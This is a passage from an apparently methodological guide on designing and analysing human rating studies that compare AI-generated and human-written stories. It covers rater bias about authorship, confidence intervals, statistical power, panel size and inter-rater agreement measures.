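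The officers also gave lower quality scores to essays they suspected were written with AI. Each step up the likelihood scale was associated with a quality score 0.13 points lower, or 0.11 points after the researchers adjusted for an automated measure of the essay's quality, the detector's verdict and the applicant's background. The detector's verdict made no significant difference after this adjustment. The school had forbidden applicants to use AI, so these officers had a reason to disapprove that a panel reading short stories would lack.

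Suppose the invented raters give the generated stories an average likelihood of being generated of 3.8, and the human-made ones 3.0. If each point of suspicion lowered scores by 0.11, as in the admissions study, the failure of blinding would have lowered the generated stories' scores by 0.8 × 0.11, or about 0.09 points, relative to the human-made ones. That is nearly all of the human writers' lead of 0.1. But the calculation assumes that suspicion lowered the scores, and raters may instead have become suspicious of stories they already thought were weak.

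### Two readings of the same link

Suppose rater E gives a generated story a 2 for originality and later marks it "very likely AI". E may have suspected that a machine wrote the story and marked it down for that. In that case the score is biased, and E might have given it a 3 if properly blinded. Or E may have given it a 2 because of its stock plot and tidy moral, and afterwards taken the same faults as signs of a machine. Then the 2 is fair, and correcting it would erase a real difference between the sources. The score and the guess are the same in both cases, so they can't be used to tell whether the score is biased.

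*Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) shows how strong the link between liking a picture and believing a human made it can be when nobody sees a label. The researchers analysed a public online test in which 11,123 people looked at 50 pictures, 26 of them AI-generated, and said whether a human had made each one. Most also named their favourite. They judged their own favourite human-made 76.6% of the time, while other people judged the same pictures human-made 54.6% of the time. After accounting for each person's general tendency to answer "human" and each picture's general appearance, the difference was 22.1 percentage points. It was almost the same for AI-generated and human-made favourites.

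In the picture test, people named a favourite after making all their guesses, so they may have chosen from the pictures they already believed were human-made. Chen and colleagues therefore reanalysed an earlier experiment in which 230 people rated ten poems, five by human poets and five by ChatGPT, before guessing who had written each. Each extra point on a seven-point quality scale made a guess of "human" 11.5 percentage points more likely. This was true of both the AI-written and the human poems.

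The readers of those poems identified the author correctly 47.3% of the time, which is worse than chance, so a link between how much raters like a work and who they guess made it doesn't show that they can tell the source. *Authorship attribution and aesthetic evaluation of AI poetry* (2026) found similar results with Japanese haiku. For several models, readers' accuracy was close to chance, and their impressions of a poem were much more closely related to whether they believed a human had written it than to whether they were right.

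How much raters' beliefs about the source bias a comparison between sources depends on how much more they suspect one source than the other. In the poetry experiment, readers judged 61% of the AI poems and 55% of the human ones to be human-written. They also rated poems they believed to be human 0.89 points higher than poems they believed to be AI-written. Even if belief alone caused that whole difference, it would have helped the AI poems by only about 0.05 points (0.06 × 0.89), and they led by 1.12. Beliefs that are mostly unrelated to the true source can greatly distort the scores of single works while barely changing the averages of the two sources.

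In *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025), an experiment with Czech poems, readers gave lower ratings to poems they believed were AI-generated, whether or not AI had written them. The researchers conclude that bias about authorship drives the evaluation, but they concede that people may have guessed "human" because they liked a poem. Their data can't show which explanation is right.

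Adjusting for quality, as the admissions researchers did, helps only to the extent that the measure captures quality. Their automated score correlated at 0.70 with the officers' ratings, so it missed some of what officers respond to. If an officer dislikes an essay's hollow tone and the automated score doesn't reflect it, the officer's good judgment will look like prejudice after the adjustment.

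To separate the readings, researchers have to control what people believe. Other participants in the poetry experiment received a label with each poem, and those told that a named poet had written the poems rated them 0.81 points higher than those told that an AI program had. This is close to the 0.89-point difference associated with people's own beliefs, so bias could be large enough to explain the link. But the labels again included poets' names, and a rater who only suspects that an AI wrote a poem may react less strongly than one who has been told so.

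The invented team could run a small version of this test with a second panel, labelling each story "human" or "AI" at random. The difference in scores between the labels would show how much belief about the source can by itself affect such readers' scores, and the team could use it as a rough upper limit for the effect of suspicion in the main study. About half the labels would be false, so the team would have to tell the raters afterwards.

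Without such a test, the team can publish the human writers' lead as a range, from about 0.01 if suspicion itself lowered the scores at the rate in the admissions study to 0.1 if suspicion only followed from the stories' faults. The team shouldn't drop the raters who guessed best, because they may be the most sensitive to the clichés in machine-written prose, and clichés are a good reason for a low originality score.

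## How many raters and how many works

The invented study found a gap of −0.1 between its generated and human-made stories. If another team repeated it with 30 new stories from each source and five new raters of the same kind, the gap would be different. The standard error of 0.11 for each average doesn't measure how different, because it leaves out the change of raters. A team can estimate the full uncertainty before collecting any scores and use the estimate to decide how many works and raters it needs.

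### The variance of the gap

Every score, like rater D's 2 earlier, breaks down into the source mean, the story's effect, the rater's severity, half of the rater's source gap and leftover noise.

The team averages all the scores for generated stories and subtracts the average for human-made ones. In a crossed design, the subtraction cancels out rater severity because severity shifts both averages by the same amount.

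The difference still depends partly on chance, because of which stories and raters were chosen and because of leftover noise. Variance (the square of the standard deviation) measures how much each contributes. By the standard error formula, averaging *m* independent values divides their variance by *m*. The variance of the difference between two independent averages is the sum of their variances.

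Suppose there are *n* works from each source and *k* raters. If *W* is the variance between works of the same source, each source's average varies by *W/n*, and the two together by 2*W/n*. If *G* is the variance of the raters' source gaps, the panel's average gap varies by *G/k*. This term has no 2 because a source gap is already a difference between the two sources. If *E* is the variance of the leftover noise, each source's average contains *nk* scores, so the noise adds 2*E/(nk)*. In total:

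variance of the gap = 2*W/n* + *G/k* + 2*E/(nk)*

The calculation for the invented study assumes *W* = 0.30 and *E* = 0.70, as in the earlier calculation about picking the best of ten stories. It also assumes *G* = 0.20, which means that about two-thirds of raters have a source gap within 0.45 points of the average. With 30 works per source and five raters, the variance is 0.020 + 0.040 + 0.009 = 0.069, and the standard error is its square root, 0.263. The 95% confidence interval around the observed gap has a half-width of 1.96 standard errors, or 0.52, so it runs from −0.62 to +0.42. The human writers could be more than half a point ahead on a five-point scale, or the model could be ahead by 0.4.

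The value of *G* is the least certain of the three. The five source gaps in the raters' table have a variance of only 0.10, and leftover noise alone would produce nearly half of that. But a variance calculated from five numbers is very rough. The 95% interval for this one is 0.04 to 0.83, so a *G* of 0.20 is still consistent with the table. A team planning a study won't have this table yet and has to take *G* from a pilot or a similar study. It is safer to guess too high than too low.

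Severity cancels only if each rater scores both sources. If the variance of severity is 0.15, as it is among the five raters, and each rater reads the 30 stories from only one source, the team needs about 3.6 times as many raters for the same precision, though each reads half as much. *How many participants do you need to detect a treatment effect*, a summary from the labour economics institute IZA, describes a similar result for experiments on whether workers repay a generous wage with extra effort. Charles Bellemare, Luc Bissonnette and Sabine Kröger calculated that these experiments need four to eight times more participants if each person sees one condition instead of both.

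### More works or more raters

The formula gives these half-widths for other designs, with the same three variances:

| Raters | Works per source | Works, 2*W/n* | Source gaps, *G/k* | Noise, 2*E/(nk)* | Half-width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30 | 0.020 | 0.067 | 0.016 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 30 | 0.020 | 0.040 | 0.009 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 60 | 0.010 | 0.040 | 0.005 | 0.46 |
| 5 | unlimited | 0 | 0.040 | 0 | 0.39 |
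| 10 | 30 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.005 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 60 | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.002 | 0.35 |
| 40 | 120 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.20 |
| unlimited | 30 | 0.020 | 0 | 0 | 0.28 |

Doubling either the raters or the stories raises the number of scores from 300 to 600, but ten raters give a half-width of 0.41, while 60 stories per source give 0.46. With five raters, the half-width can't fall much below 0.4 however many stories they read, because *G/k* doesn't depend on *n*. This limit comes from sampling only five people's tastes, so it would remain even if the panel's average scores were highly reliable, in the sense that they ranked the stories consistently.

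For a fixed number of scores, the uncertainty is smallest when 2*W/n* equals *G/k*, which happens when *n/k* = 2*W/G*. That ratio is 3 here, so the number of works per source should be three times the number of raters. The best use of 600 scores is therefore ten raters and 30 works per source. For 300 scores it is about seven raters and 21 works per source, which gives a half-width of 0.51. The team's design gives 0.52, so it already divides the scores sensibly between raters and works, but 300 scores are too few to answer the question.

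Getting the half-width down to 0.20 takes 40 raters and 120 works per source. At 250 words a minute, each rater would need 16 hours to read all 240 stories of 1,000 words, and the whole panel would need 640 hours. If each rater instead reads only 60 stories, 30 from each source, and every story gets ten readers, the half-width rises only to 0.21 and the panel's reading time falls to 160 hours. The design is no longer fully crossed, but differences in rater severity still cancel because each rater reads equal numbers from both sources. Only the noise term grows, and it was already tiny.

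The half-widths in the table are also too small when there are few raters. The multiplier of 1.96 assumes that the team knows the three variances, but it has to estimate them from its own scores. If a variance is estimated from five raters alone, the right multiplier is 2.78. The team can estimate the stories' share of the variance more precisely, so the multiplier for the whole gap lies between the two. Satterthwaite's approximation, a standard method, gives about 2.32, which widens the invented study's half-width from 0.52 to 0.61. With ten raters the correction is small, from 0.41 to 0.43, but with three raters the half-width grows from 0.63 to about 1.0, a quarter of the scale.

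The formula can also give a rough idea of the precision of published studies. The chess study by Feng and colleagues had eight experts and ten puzzles per source. If their scores vary in the same proportions as the invented ones, the half-width is 0.63 on a five-point scale, or about 0.47 on the experts' scale from 0 to 3. The booklet puzzles led the book puzzles by 0.09 for creativity and 0.34 for fun, both smaller than the half-width. They led the Lichess puzzles by 0.78 for creativity, which is larger than the half-width.

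### 1,682 readers and six stories

Some studies have the opposite problem, with many raters but few works. Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University recruited 1,682 adults for an experiment published in 2026 in *Judgment and Decision Making*. Each participant read one of six short stories. People wrote three of them, and ChatGPT wrote the other three on comparable themes. The researchers told each participant that the author was a person or an AI, sometimes falsely.

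According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings, Study Finds*, the ChatGPT stories received higher average ratings for quality and engagement than the human-written ones. Readers also rated stories higher when they believed a person had written them, whoever the author was. An earlier version of the paper, *Bot or not*, had 1,498 readers in this experiment, and its abstract concludes that AI programs "can generate human-level creative work".

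With three works per source, the works term in the formula is 2 × 0.30 / 3 = 0.20, so the half-width is at least 0.88 on a five-point scale, however many raters take part. In the invented study, 60 stories and five readers gave a half-width of 0.52.

Because each participant read one story, differences in reader severity didn't cancel, but with so many readers this hardly matters. With the example's variances, the 1,682 readers together contribute about 0.002 to the variance of the gap, and the six stories contribute 0.20. An analysis that included only the variance from readers would give a half-width of 0.09. That is the right half-width for comparing how much people like these three ChatGPT stories and these three human ones, but it is about ten times too small for comparing ChatGPT's stories with human stories in general.

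Testing the gap between two sources against only the variation among readers can produce many false discoveries. Suppose that readers like ChatGPT's stories and human stories equally well on average, and that many teams each pick three stories from each source and recruit 1,682 readers. If they tested the gap this way, about 84% of the teams would find a statistically significant difference. About half of these differences would favour ChatGPT and half the human writers, depending on which stories each team happened to pick.

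Matching the themes may narrow the interval somewhat. If theme accounted for half of the variance between stories, matching would remove that half, and the smallest possible half-width would fall to 0.62. The real scores may also vary less between stories than the invented ones, but three stories per source are too few to estimate how much they vary, so readers of the study can't check this.

Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers' tastes* (2026) reported that each participant had read six stories. That would have made the design crossed and removed the effect of rater severity, but the limit of 0.88 would have stayed the same because the number of stories would not have changed.

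Sears and Weisberg also ran two experiments in which 905 participants each read a human and a ChatGPT story on the same theme and guessed which was human. They were right about 40% of the time in one experiment and 52% in the other. The Star's headline, *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026), covers short stories in general. But people who can't tell the difference should be right about half the time, so something in the stories from the experiment with the 40% score probably led readers to the wrong answer. Other stories might have led them to the right one.

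Using more stories can make the same kind of experiment much more precise. Appel and colleagues also had each of their 380 readers read only one story, but they used 200 stories, which would give a half-width of about 0.24 with the example's variances. If Sears and Weisberg had spread their 1,682 readers over 200 stories, their half-width would have been about 0.18.

Farrell used one story by Moravia and two by ChatGPT, so the works term is 0.30 / 1 + 0.30 / 2 = 0.45. The half-width of the 95% confidence interval is therefore at least 1.3 points on a five-point scale, however many library visitors rated the stories.

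### Works as a sample

The psychologist Herbert Clark described this problem in 1973 in *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy*. Researchers would compare, say, how quickly people recognise nouns and verbs, using a list of each, and then test only whether the difference would hold for other people. Clark pointed out that they also had to test whether it would hold for other words. A "fixed effect" is a factor whose tested values are the only ones of interest, and the fallacy is to treat a handful of words this way while drawing conclusions about the whole language.

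Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated experiments to see how often the usual tests would report an effect that did not exist. Some of these tests allow only for variation between people, and others only for variation between words. In extreme cases, both kinds gave false positives at ten or more times the intended rate, which is at least half the time for a test with an intended rate of 5%.

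The same reasoning applies to any experiment that uses examples to stand for a category. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017) describe a study in which participants respond to faces from two ethnic groups, and the researchers want a conclusion that holds for other participants and other faces. Similarly, a comparison of stories from two sources should hold for other stories from those sources. In therapy research, a comparison of two treatments should hold for other therapists as well as other patients.

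*Statistical power and optimal design in experiments* (Westfall, Kenny and Judd, 2014) gives methods for planning a study that account for both the sample of participants and the sample of stimuli, such as faces, words or stories. The usual methods for choosing a sample size assume that the stimuli add no random variation, so they give only a number of participants, and recruiting more people always appears to fix low power.

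### Statistical power

Power is the probability that a study will find a statistically significant difference when a real one of a given size exists. Researchers conventionally aim for 80%. Suppose 65% of people prefer one chatbot to another. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) calculate in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* that a study asking 100 people will detect this preference more than 80% of the time, while one asking 25 will detect it only about 30% of the time.

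In a rating study, 80% power requires the true gap to be about 2.8 times the standard error. The invented study's standard error is 0.263, so it can reliably detect only a gap of 0.74 or more. If the human writers were truly ahead by 0.3 points, a difference that an editor might care about, the study would have about a one in five chance of finding it. The other four times, the team would see no significant difference and might be tempted to report parity. (A team that wants to show that two sources are equivalent has to plan its numbers with a different calculation.)

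Low power also makes significant results less reliable. In the invented study, an observed gap must be at least 0.52 to be significant. If the true gap is 0.3, every significant result in the right direction will overstate it by at least 70%. If the true gap is 0.1, about one significant result in seven will rank the wrong source higher. Statisticians call the overstatement a Type M (magnitude) error and the wrong ranking a Type S (sign) error.

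Card and colleagues reviewed 41 language technology papers from a major 2019 conference. All the papers had people rate texts on a numerical scale, and the review compared each new system with the best existing one. Three people rated each text in 57% of the experiments, and 69% of the experiments used 100 texts or fewer. About a third did not report how many ratings each text received.

The researchers then simulated experiments, taking the amounts of variation from several large datasets of human ratings. They generated scores for imaginary texts of varying quality from imaginary raters who differed in severity and in how they responded to each system, and they built in a known difference between the systems. They ran a significance test on the scores, repeated the whole process many times, and counted how often the test detected the difference. Any team can do the same for its own study,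 including one with an irregular design, such as a panel in which some raters drop out.

With variation typical of those datasets, three raters and 100 texts gave less than 80% power unless the systems differed by at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.8 points on a five-point scale. The result is similar with the invented example's variances, where three raters and 100 works per source give 80% power to detect a gap of 0.78 points. Even in datasets where scores varied less, Card and colleagues found that detecting a gap of 0.05, or 0.2 points on a five-point scale, took at least ten raters per text with 100 texts.

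The systems in these datasets are old, and current models produce texts that differ much less from one another and from human writing. Detecting smaller differences requires more raters and more works, so the problem has probably worsened. The median was still three raters in the recent papers that Mei and colleagues surveyed.

### Recent advice on the number of raters

In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Google researchers Flip Korn and Chris Welty (2026) revisit the question with larger simulations. They describe a choice between breadth and depth. A restaurant could ask 1,000 people to try one meal each (breadth), or 20 people to try the same 50 meals (depth). They report that the usual one, three or five raters per item are often too few, and that researchers often need more than ten. A total of about 1,000 ratings can be enough if researchers divide them well between items and raters.

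Adding items helps more than adding raters when a study measures whether a model's answers match the majority opinion, but a study that aims to capture the full range of opinion needs more raters per item. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, found that even five to ten responses per item were not enough for many common measures.

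These simulations treat each rating as if it came from a different person. In a real study, the same people rate many items, and their habits affect all of their scores. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, May 2026) tested how much this matters. The study used 350 chatbot conversations that the same 123 people had all rated for safety. It simulated two models from these ratings, one that answered just as the human raters did and one that had a share of its answers changed at random, and checked how easily a test could identify the better one.

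They did this in two ways. In one, they drew a set of raters and kept all of their ratings together, as in a real crossed study. In the other, they drew new raters separately for each conversation, which removes the effect of individual rating habits. With 5,000 ratings, 40 per conversation, and agreement with the majority as the measure, the p-value was 0.045 with the first method and 0.019 with the second. The second p-value was lower only because that method did not account for who had given each rating.

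The effect was larger for social media comments that raters labelled for toxicity in batches of 20. The better model's lead in agreement with the majority became significant with 500 labels when the researchers ignored the batches, but only with 2,500 when they accounted for them. Pandita and colleagues recommend that builders of such datasets consider using more raters per item. They also note that public datasets often leave out the rater identifiers needed for this analysis.

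In the invented study, the mistake would also come from treating the 300 scores as the opinions of 300 separate people. The team would then divide the variation in severity and source gaps by the number of scores instead of the number of raters, and calculate a half-width of about 0.35 instead of 0.52. The team can avoid this by saving a rater code with every score, which takes almost no effort.

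These numbers do not carry over to judgments of quality, however. Korn, Welty, Pandita and their colleagues worked mainly with labels for safety, toxicity and offensiveness, and they measured how well a simulated model reproduced those labels. A panel that rates stories has no correct labels to reproduce. It compares the average scores of two sets of stories, and the precision of that comparison depends on how much stories and source gaps vary. With the example's variances, 13 raters and 39 works per source give 1,014 scores, close to Korn and Welty's 1,000, but the half-width is still 0.36. That would be enough to establish a large difference, but a result of −0.1 would not rule out a human lead of 0.4.

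### The case for small expert panels

All of this favours large panels, but it is hard to recruit many people who know a field well. Some psychologists think the preference for large samples has gone too far. *Small is beautiful* (Smith and Little, 2018) defends experiments in which a few people each provide many observations. In the nineteenth century, Hermann Ebbinghaus worked out how people forget by testing only himself, and Gustav Fechner did most of his perception experiments on himself. Both found laws that are still in the textbooks. Modern vision researchers often test two or three people, frequently from their own laboratory, and Smith and Little see no sign that findings from such small samples fail to replicate more often than other findings in psychology.

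Smith and Little mainly argue that each person in a small experiment is a complete study. If a researcher measures one observer precisely enough to establish an effect, each additional observer is a replication. An average over many people, each measured once, can hide the fact that they respond quite differently. Smith and Little also think psychologists collect large samples partly to make up for poor measurements, when they could improve the measurements instead.

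The invented team could borrow this approach by reporting each rater's source gap with its own confidence interval. But 30 stories per source are too few for each rater to count as a complete study. The variance of one rater's gap is 2(*W* + *E*)/*n*, which gives the interval a half-width of 0.51, so even rater E's gap of −0.5 could be due to chance. With 120 stories per source, the half-width would be 0.25, and gaps like those of raters A, D and E could each be distinguished from zero. Each rater would have to read for 16 hours, which an editor might accept as paid work over several weeks.

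The five raters would still not be fully separate replications, because they would all read the same stories. If the team happened to commission unusually good human stories, all five would prefer them, and their agreement would look like strong evidence about human writers in general. Giving each rater different stories would fix this, but the team could then no longer tell whether two raters disagreed because their tastes differed or because they had read different stories.

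A more basic limit is that originality scores don't meet the two conditions that let vision scientists rely on a few observers. Smith and Little quote one such scientist, John Ross, who explains that measurements in his field are precise and people differ little from one another. Two people with normal sight will detect a faint light at roughly the same brightness, but raters A and E disagree about which source is better. Smith and Little also treat estimating what a whole population does as a secondary aim, whereas a parity claim is usually about a whole population.

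*Power, Dominance, and Constraint*, a 2018 article on different traditions in experimental psychology, concludes that adding people increases power more than adding trials for each person. The formula gives the same result for the invented study, where doubling the raters narrowed the interval about twice as much as doubling the stories.

A small expert panel works best when the difference is large. Critics scored Patricio Pron's synopses at roughly twice GPT-4's average for creativity, and a few critics were enough to make that result convincing. A small panel also works when the claim concerns the panel itself. A magazine whose five editors choose all of its fiction wants to know what those five think, not how other editors might respond. *G/k* then drops out of the formula, and the half-width for the invented study falls from 0.52 to 0.34. The magazine could learn a good deal from five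 raters if it gave them enough stories to read, but its report would have to say that the findings apply to its own editors.

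## Measuring agreement and averaging the scores

The invented team now has 300 scores from five raters. Before averaging them, it should measure how closely the raters agree, because a story's average means little if its five scores are unrelated. Mei and colleagues found that only 51% of the papers with more than one rater reported any measure of agreement.

### Four measures of agreement

Percent agreement is the share of works to which two raters gave the same answer. It overstates how well raters agree when one answer is much more common than the others. Suppose two raters each mark six of the 60 stories as original and 54 as unoriginal, but they never mark the same story as original. They disagree about 12 stories and agree about the other 48, so their percent agreement is 80%, although they have no shared idea of which stories are original.

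Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the two raters would match if each kept the same proportions of answers but assigned them to stories at random. Both would answer "unoriginal" for 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the stories and "original" for 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so chance agreement is 82%. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or −0.11. It is negative because the raters agreed slightly less often than expected by chance.

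The correction can be large in real studies too. When Mei and colleagues trained three assistants to read papers, the assistants matched the lead authors on 81% of the yes-or-no questions, but kappa was only 0.51 because chance alone would have produced about 61% agreement.

James (2026) warns in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to choosing among these statistics, that kappa can be low despite high agreement when one answer dominates. A newer measure, Gwet's AC1, estimates chance agreement differently and is more stable in such cases. But for the two raters above, AC1 is 0.76, which suggests good agreement even though they never agreed that a story was original. Kappa is the better guide when the rare answer is the one of interest.

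Plain kappa is a poor choice for scores from 1 to 5 because it treats a 4 and a 5 as disagreeing just as much as a 1 and a 5. Weighted kappa penalizes small differences less than large ones. In its most common form, the penalty grows with the square of the difference, so scores four points apart get 16 times the penalty of scores one point apart. However, it compares only two raters at a time, and a panel of five contains ten pairs.

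Krippendorff's alpha handles any number of raters and copes with missing scores. It compares the disagreement that researchers observe with the disagreement they would expect by chance:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

For scores treated as numbers, disagreement is usually the squared difference between two scores. The invented study's variances are 0.30 between stories from the same source, 0.15 for rater severity and 0.70 for leftover noise. Two raters' scores for the same story differ only through severity and noise, so their squared difference averages 2 × (0.15 + 0.70) = 1.70. Their scores for different stories also differ because of the stories, which raises the average to 2 × (0.30 + 0.15 + 0.70) = 2.30. Alpha is therefore about 1 − 1.70 / 2.30, or 0.26.

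The intraclass correlation, or ICC, measures reliability directly, as the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between works. Of its several versions, "absolute agreement" counts differences in rater severity as disagreement, which gives 0.30 / 1.15 = 0.26, the same as alpha. "Consistency" ignores those differences and measures only whether the raters put the stories in a similar order, which gives 0.30 / 1.00 = 0.30.

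In *Intraclass correlation*, Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019) recommend calculating all the single-rater versions of the coefficient, because a consistency figure higher than the absolute-agreement figure indicates systematic differences between raters. The invented study has a crossed design, so differences in rater severity cancel out and the consistency version is the relevant one. If different raters had scored different stories, the team would need the absolute-agreement version.

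| Measure | What it corrects for | Raters | Suits scores from 1 to 5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | Nothing | Two at a time | No |
| Cohen's kappa | Chance agreement | Two | No |
| Weighted kappa | Chance, with credit for near misses | Two | Yes |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Chance, for any number of raters | Two or more | Yes, if the team picks a distance for ordered scores |
| Intraclass correlation | Noise and, in some versions, severity | Two or more | Yes, if the team treats the scores as numbers |

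### One rater or the whole panel

A single-rater reliability of 0.30 looks alarming, but the team will use the average of five raters, which is more reliable than any one of them. The Spearman–Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910, predicts by how much:

reliability of the average = *k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

Here *r* is the reliability of one rater and *k* is the number of raters. For the invented panel, the reliability of the average is 5 × 0.30 / (1 + 4 × 0.30) = 1.5 / 2.2, or 0.68. Averaging keeps the real differences between stories and divides the noise variance by five, so 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.70/5) gives the same answer.

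| Raters | Reliability of their average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.81 |
| 21 | 0.90 |

The first few raters help most. Going from one rater to five adds 0.38, and going from ten to 21 adds only 0.09.

Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, argue that researchers who publish averaged ratings should report the reliability of the average. They say many report only the reliability of a single rater, which understates how reliable their data are. They collected new ratings twice for WordSim-353, a well-known set of word pairs that people score for similarity, and calculated the panel's reliability in three ways, one of them analytical. The three methods gave very similar results.

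The choice of figure can also change the label a study gives its data. Koo and Li's cut-offs, which *Literature review of stroke assessment for upper-extremity physical function* applies to medical measurements, rate an ICC below 0.5 as poor, 0.5 to 0.75 as moderate, 0.75 to 0.9 as good and above 0.9 as excellent. The invented scores would be "poor" if a study reported 0.30 and "moderate" if it reported 0.68. Koo and Li ask researchers to state whether the figure describes one rater or an average, whether it measures consistency or absolute agreement, and how wide its confidence interval is.

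The formula assumes that new raters resemble the existing ones. If the team added five hurried crowd workers to five attentive readers, the reliability could rise by much less than predicted, or even fall. Averaging the scores of an ordinary-sized panel also won't give reliable results for a criterion on which people hardly agree. Singh and colleagues found an alpha of 0.036 for originality. At that level, the average of three raters would have a reliability of about 0.10, and reaching 0.80 would take more than 100 raters.

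### Noise or taste

Agreement can be low because the raters are careless or confused, or because they read carefully and like different things, and the coefficient does not show which. It will also be low if the stories are very similar. If the variance between stories were 0.10 instead of 0.30, the same five raters with the same habits would have a single-rater reliability of 0.125.

High agreement doesn't prove that the ratings are good. James points out that raters can agree because the guidelines were oversimplified or biased, and that tight deadlines push raters towards superficial judgments, which may inflate agreement.

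Having raters score the same stories twice can separate chance from taste. If the leftover variance of 0.70 is all chance, a rater's first and second scores will correlate at 0.30, the same as the scores of two different raters. If 0.40 of the 0.70 is settled taste and 0.30 is chance, a rater's first and second scores will correlate at (0.30 + 0.40) / 1.00 = 0.70, while the scores of two different raters will still correlate at 0.30. The larger the gap between these two correlations, the more of the disagreement is taste.

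The invented team could repeat 12 of the 60 stories in a later session, which would add at most 48 minutes of reading for each rater. Twelve pairs of scores from one rater are too few to be useful, since a true correlation of 0.70 would come with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.2 to 0.9. Pooling the 60 pairs from all five raters would narrow the interval to about 0.5 to 0.8, enough to rule out 0.30. The second reading should come some weeks after the first, because a rater who remembers giving a story a 2 will probably give it a 2 again, which would make their taste look more consistent than it is.

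If the disagreement is noise, clearer instructions and shorter sessions may reduce it, and averaging over more raters will reduce its effect on the average. If raters differ in taste, adding more of them would still make the average more stable, but the result would depend on who was on the panel. James recommends publishing the spread of answers alongside the agreement coefficient and checking whether particular groups of raters disagree systematically.

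### The order of averaging

The safe order is to average the raters' scores for each story, then average the 30 story averages for each source. When every rater scores every story, any order gives the same means of 3.4 and 3.5. But the order affects the standard error, which would be about 0.09 instead of 0.11 if the team treated the 150 single scores as if each came from a different story.

The mean can depend on the averaging method when some stories have more ratings than others. If one story has five ratings averaging 4 and another has a single rating of 2, pooling the six ratings gives 22 / 6 = 3.67, while averaging the two story means gives 3.0. Pooling gives the first story five times the weight of the second only because it has five times as many ratings.

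Averaging in the right order doesn't help if the raters are unevenly spread across the sources. Suppose each story has just one rating, and one of two raters scores everything a full point lower than the other. The strict rater happens to read 20 of the 30 generated stories but only 10 of the 30 human-made ones, and the lenient rater reads the rest. Neither sees any difference between the sources:

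| Rater | Generated stories | Human-made stories |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 20 stories, average 2.5 | 10 stories, average 2.5 |
| Lenient | 10 stories, average 3.5 | 20 stories, average 3.5 |
| Both | 30 stories, average 2.83 | 30 stories, average 3.17 |

The human writers lead by 0.33, more than three times the gap in the invented study, and the whole lead comes from which raters read which pieces. This can easily happen on a crowdsourcing website, where workers take as many tasks as they like, or when a rater drops out halfway through an unbalanced schedule.

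A team that has collected such scores can calculate the gap for each rater and then average the gaps. Here both gaps are zero, so the false lead disappears. This works only if each rater scored works from both sources and the team recorded which rater gave each score.

### Centring and standardising

Researchers often adjust each rater's scores before averaging them. One adjustment, centring, subtracts the rater's own mean from each score. Rater D averages 2.95 over all the stories and rater E averages 3.85, so a 2 becomes −0.95 from D and −1.85 from E. E's centred score is lower because a 2 is a harsher score from a more generous rater.

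In a crossed design, centring doesn't change the gap between the sources. With uneven assignment it does, and in the example above it removes the false lead completely, since each rater's centred scores average zero for both sources. This happens only because the sources were really equal. If human-made stories were truly better by 0.4, the strict rater's mean would be low partly because that rater had read more of the weaker generated stories. Centring would remove some of the real difference along with the severity, and the team would find a gap of about 0.36.

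The error grows as the assignment becomes more lopsided. If one rater reads all the generated stories and the other reads all the human-made ones, each source's centred average is exactly zero, so the sources appear equal whatever the raters thought. Comparing the sources within each rater is safer, because it recovers the full 0.4 when the assignment is uneven and can't be calculated when each rater has read only one source.

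Standardising divides each centred score by the standard deviation of that rater's scores. This helps when some raters use the whole scale and others stay between 3 and 4, because otherwise the raters with the widest spread of scores dominate the panel's ranking of the stories.

Standardising can badly distort the scores of a rater who hardly uses the scale. Suppose a rater gives 58 of the 60 stories a 2 and two human-made stories a 3. The standard deviation is 0.18, so each 3 is more than five standard deviations above the rater's mean, and the rater's source gap of 0.07 points becomes 0.37 standard deviations. Rater E uses the whole scale, and a gap of half a point becomes about 0.5 standard deviations, so the first rater's two 3s count for nearly as much as Rater E's strong and consistent preference.

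Standardising scores also erases real differences in how strongly raters feel. A rater who gives 1s and 5s may habitually exaggerate or may see larger differences than the others do, and standardising removes the extra spread in both cases. Like rankings, standardised scores can't show whether the stories were any good, because every rater's average is zero.

The invented team has a crossed design, so it should use the raw scores for its main result. If it also wants to report standardised scores, it should record that plan before it sees the data, for the same reason that it fixes its exclusion rules in advance.

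### Ordered categories treated as numbers

Averaging the scores treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5. But the raters have only agreed that 5 is better than 4, and a story may have to improve far more to go from "good" to "excellent" than from "bad" to "poor". Statisticians call such data ordinal because the categories have an order but no fixed distances between them.

Almost everyone averages ordinal ratings. Liddell and Kruschke (2018), in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, surveyed articles in three psychology journals that mentioned Likert scales, which run from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Every article that analysed ordinal data had treated the categories as plain numbers. Liddell and Kruschke show that this can produce differences where none exist, miss real ones, and even reverse the order of two groups. In one example using film ratings,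 the standard analysis and one designed for ordered categories strongly support opposite conclusions.

A reversal can happen when scores pile up at one end of the scale and one source varies more than the other. Suppose raters judge each story's originality on a continuous scale, then give a 5 to anything above 4.5, a 4 to anything between 3.5 and 4.5, and so on. The human-made stories average 4.8 on the continuous scale but vary widely, with a standard deviation of 2. The generated stories average 4.4 and vary little, with a standard deviation of 0.6.

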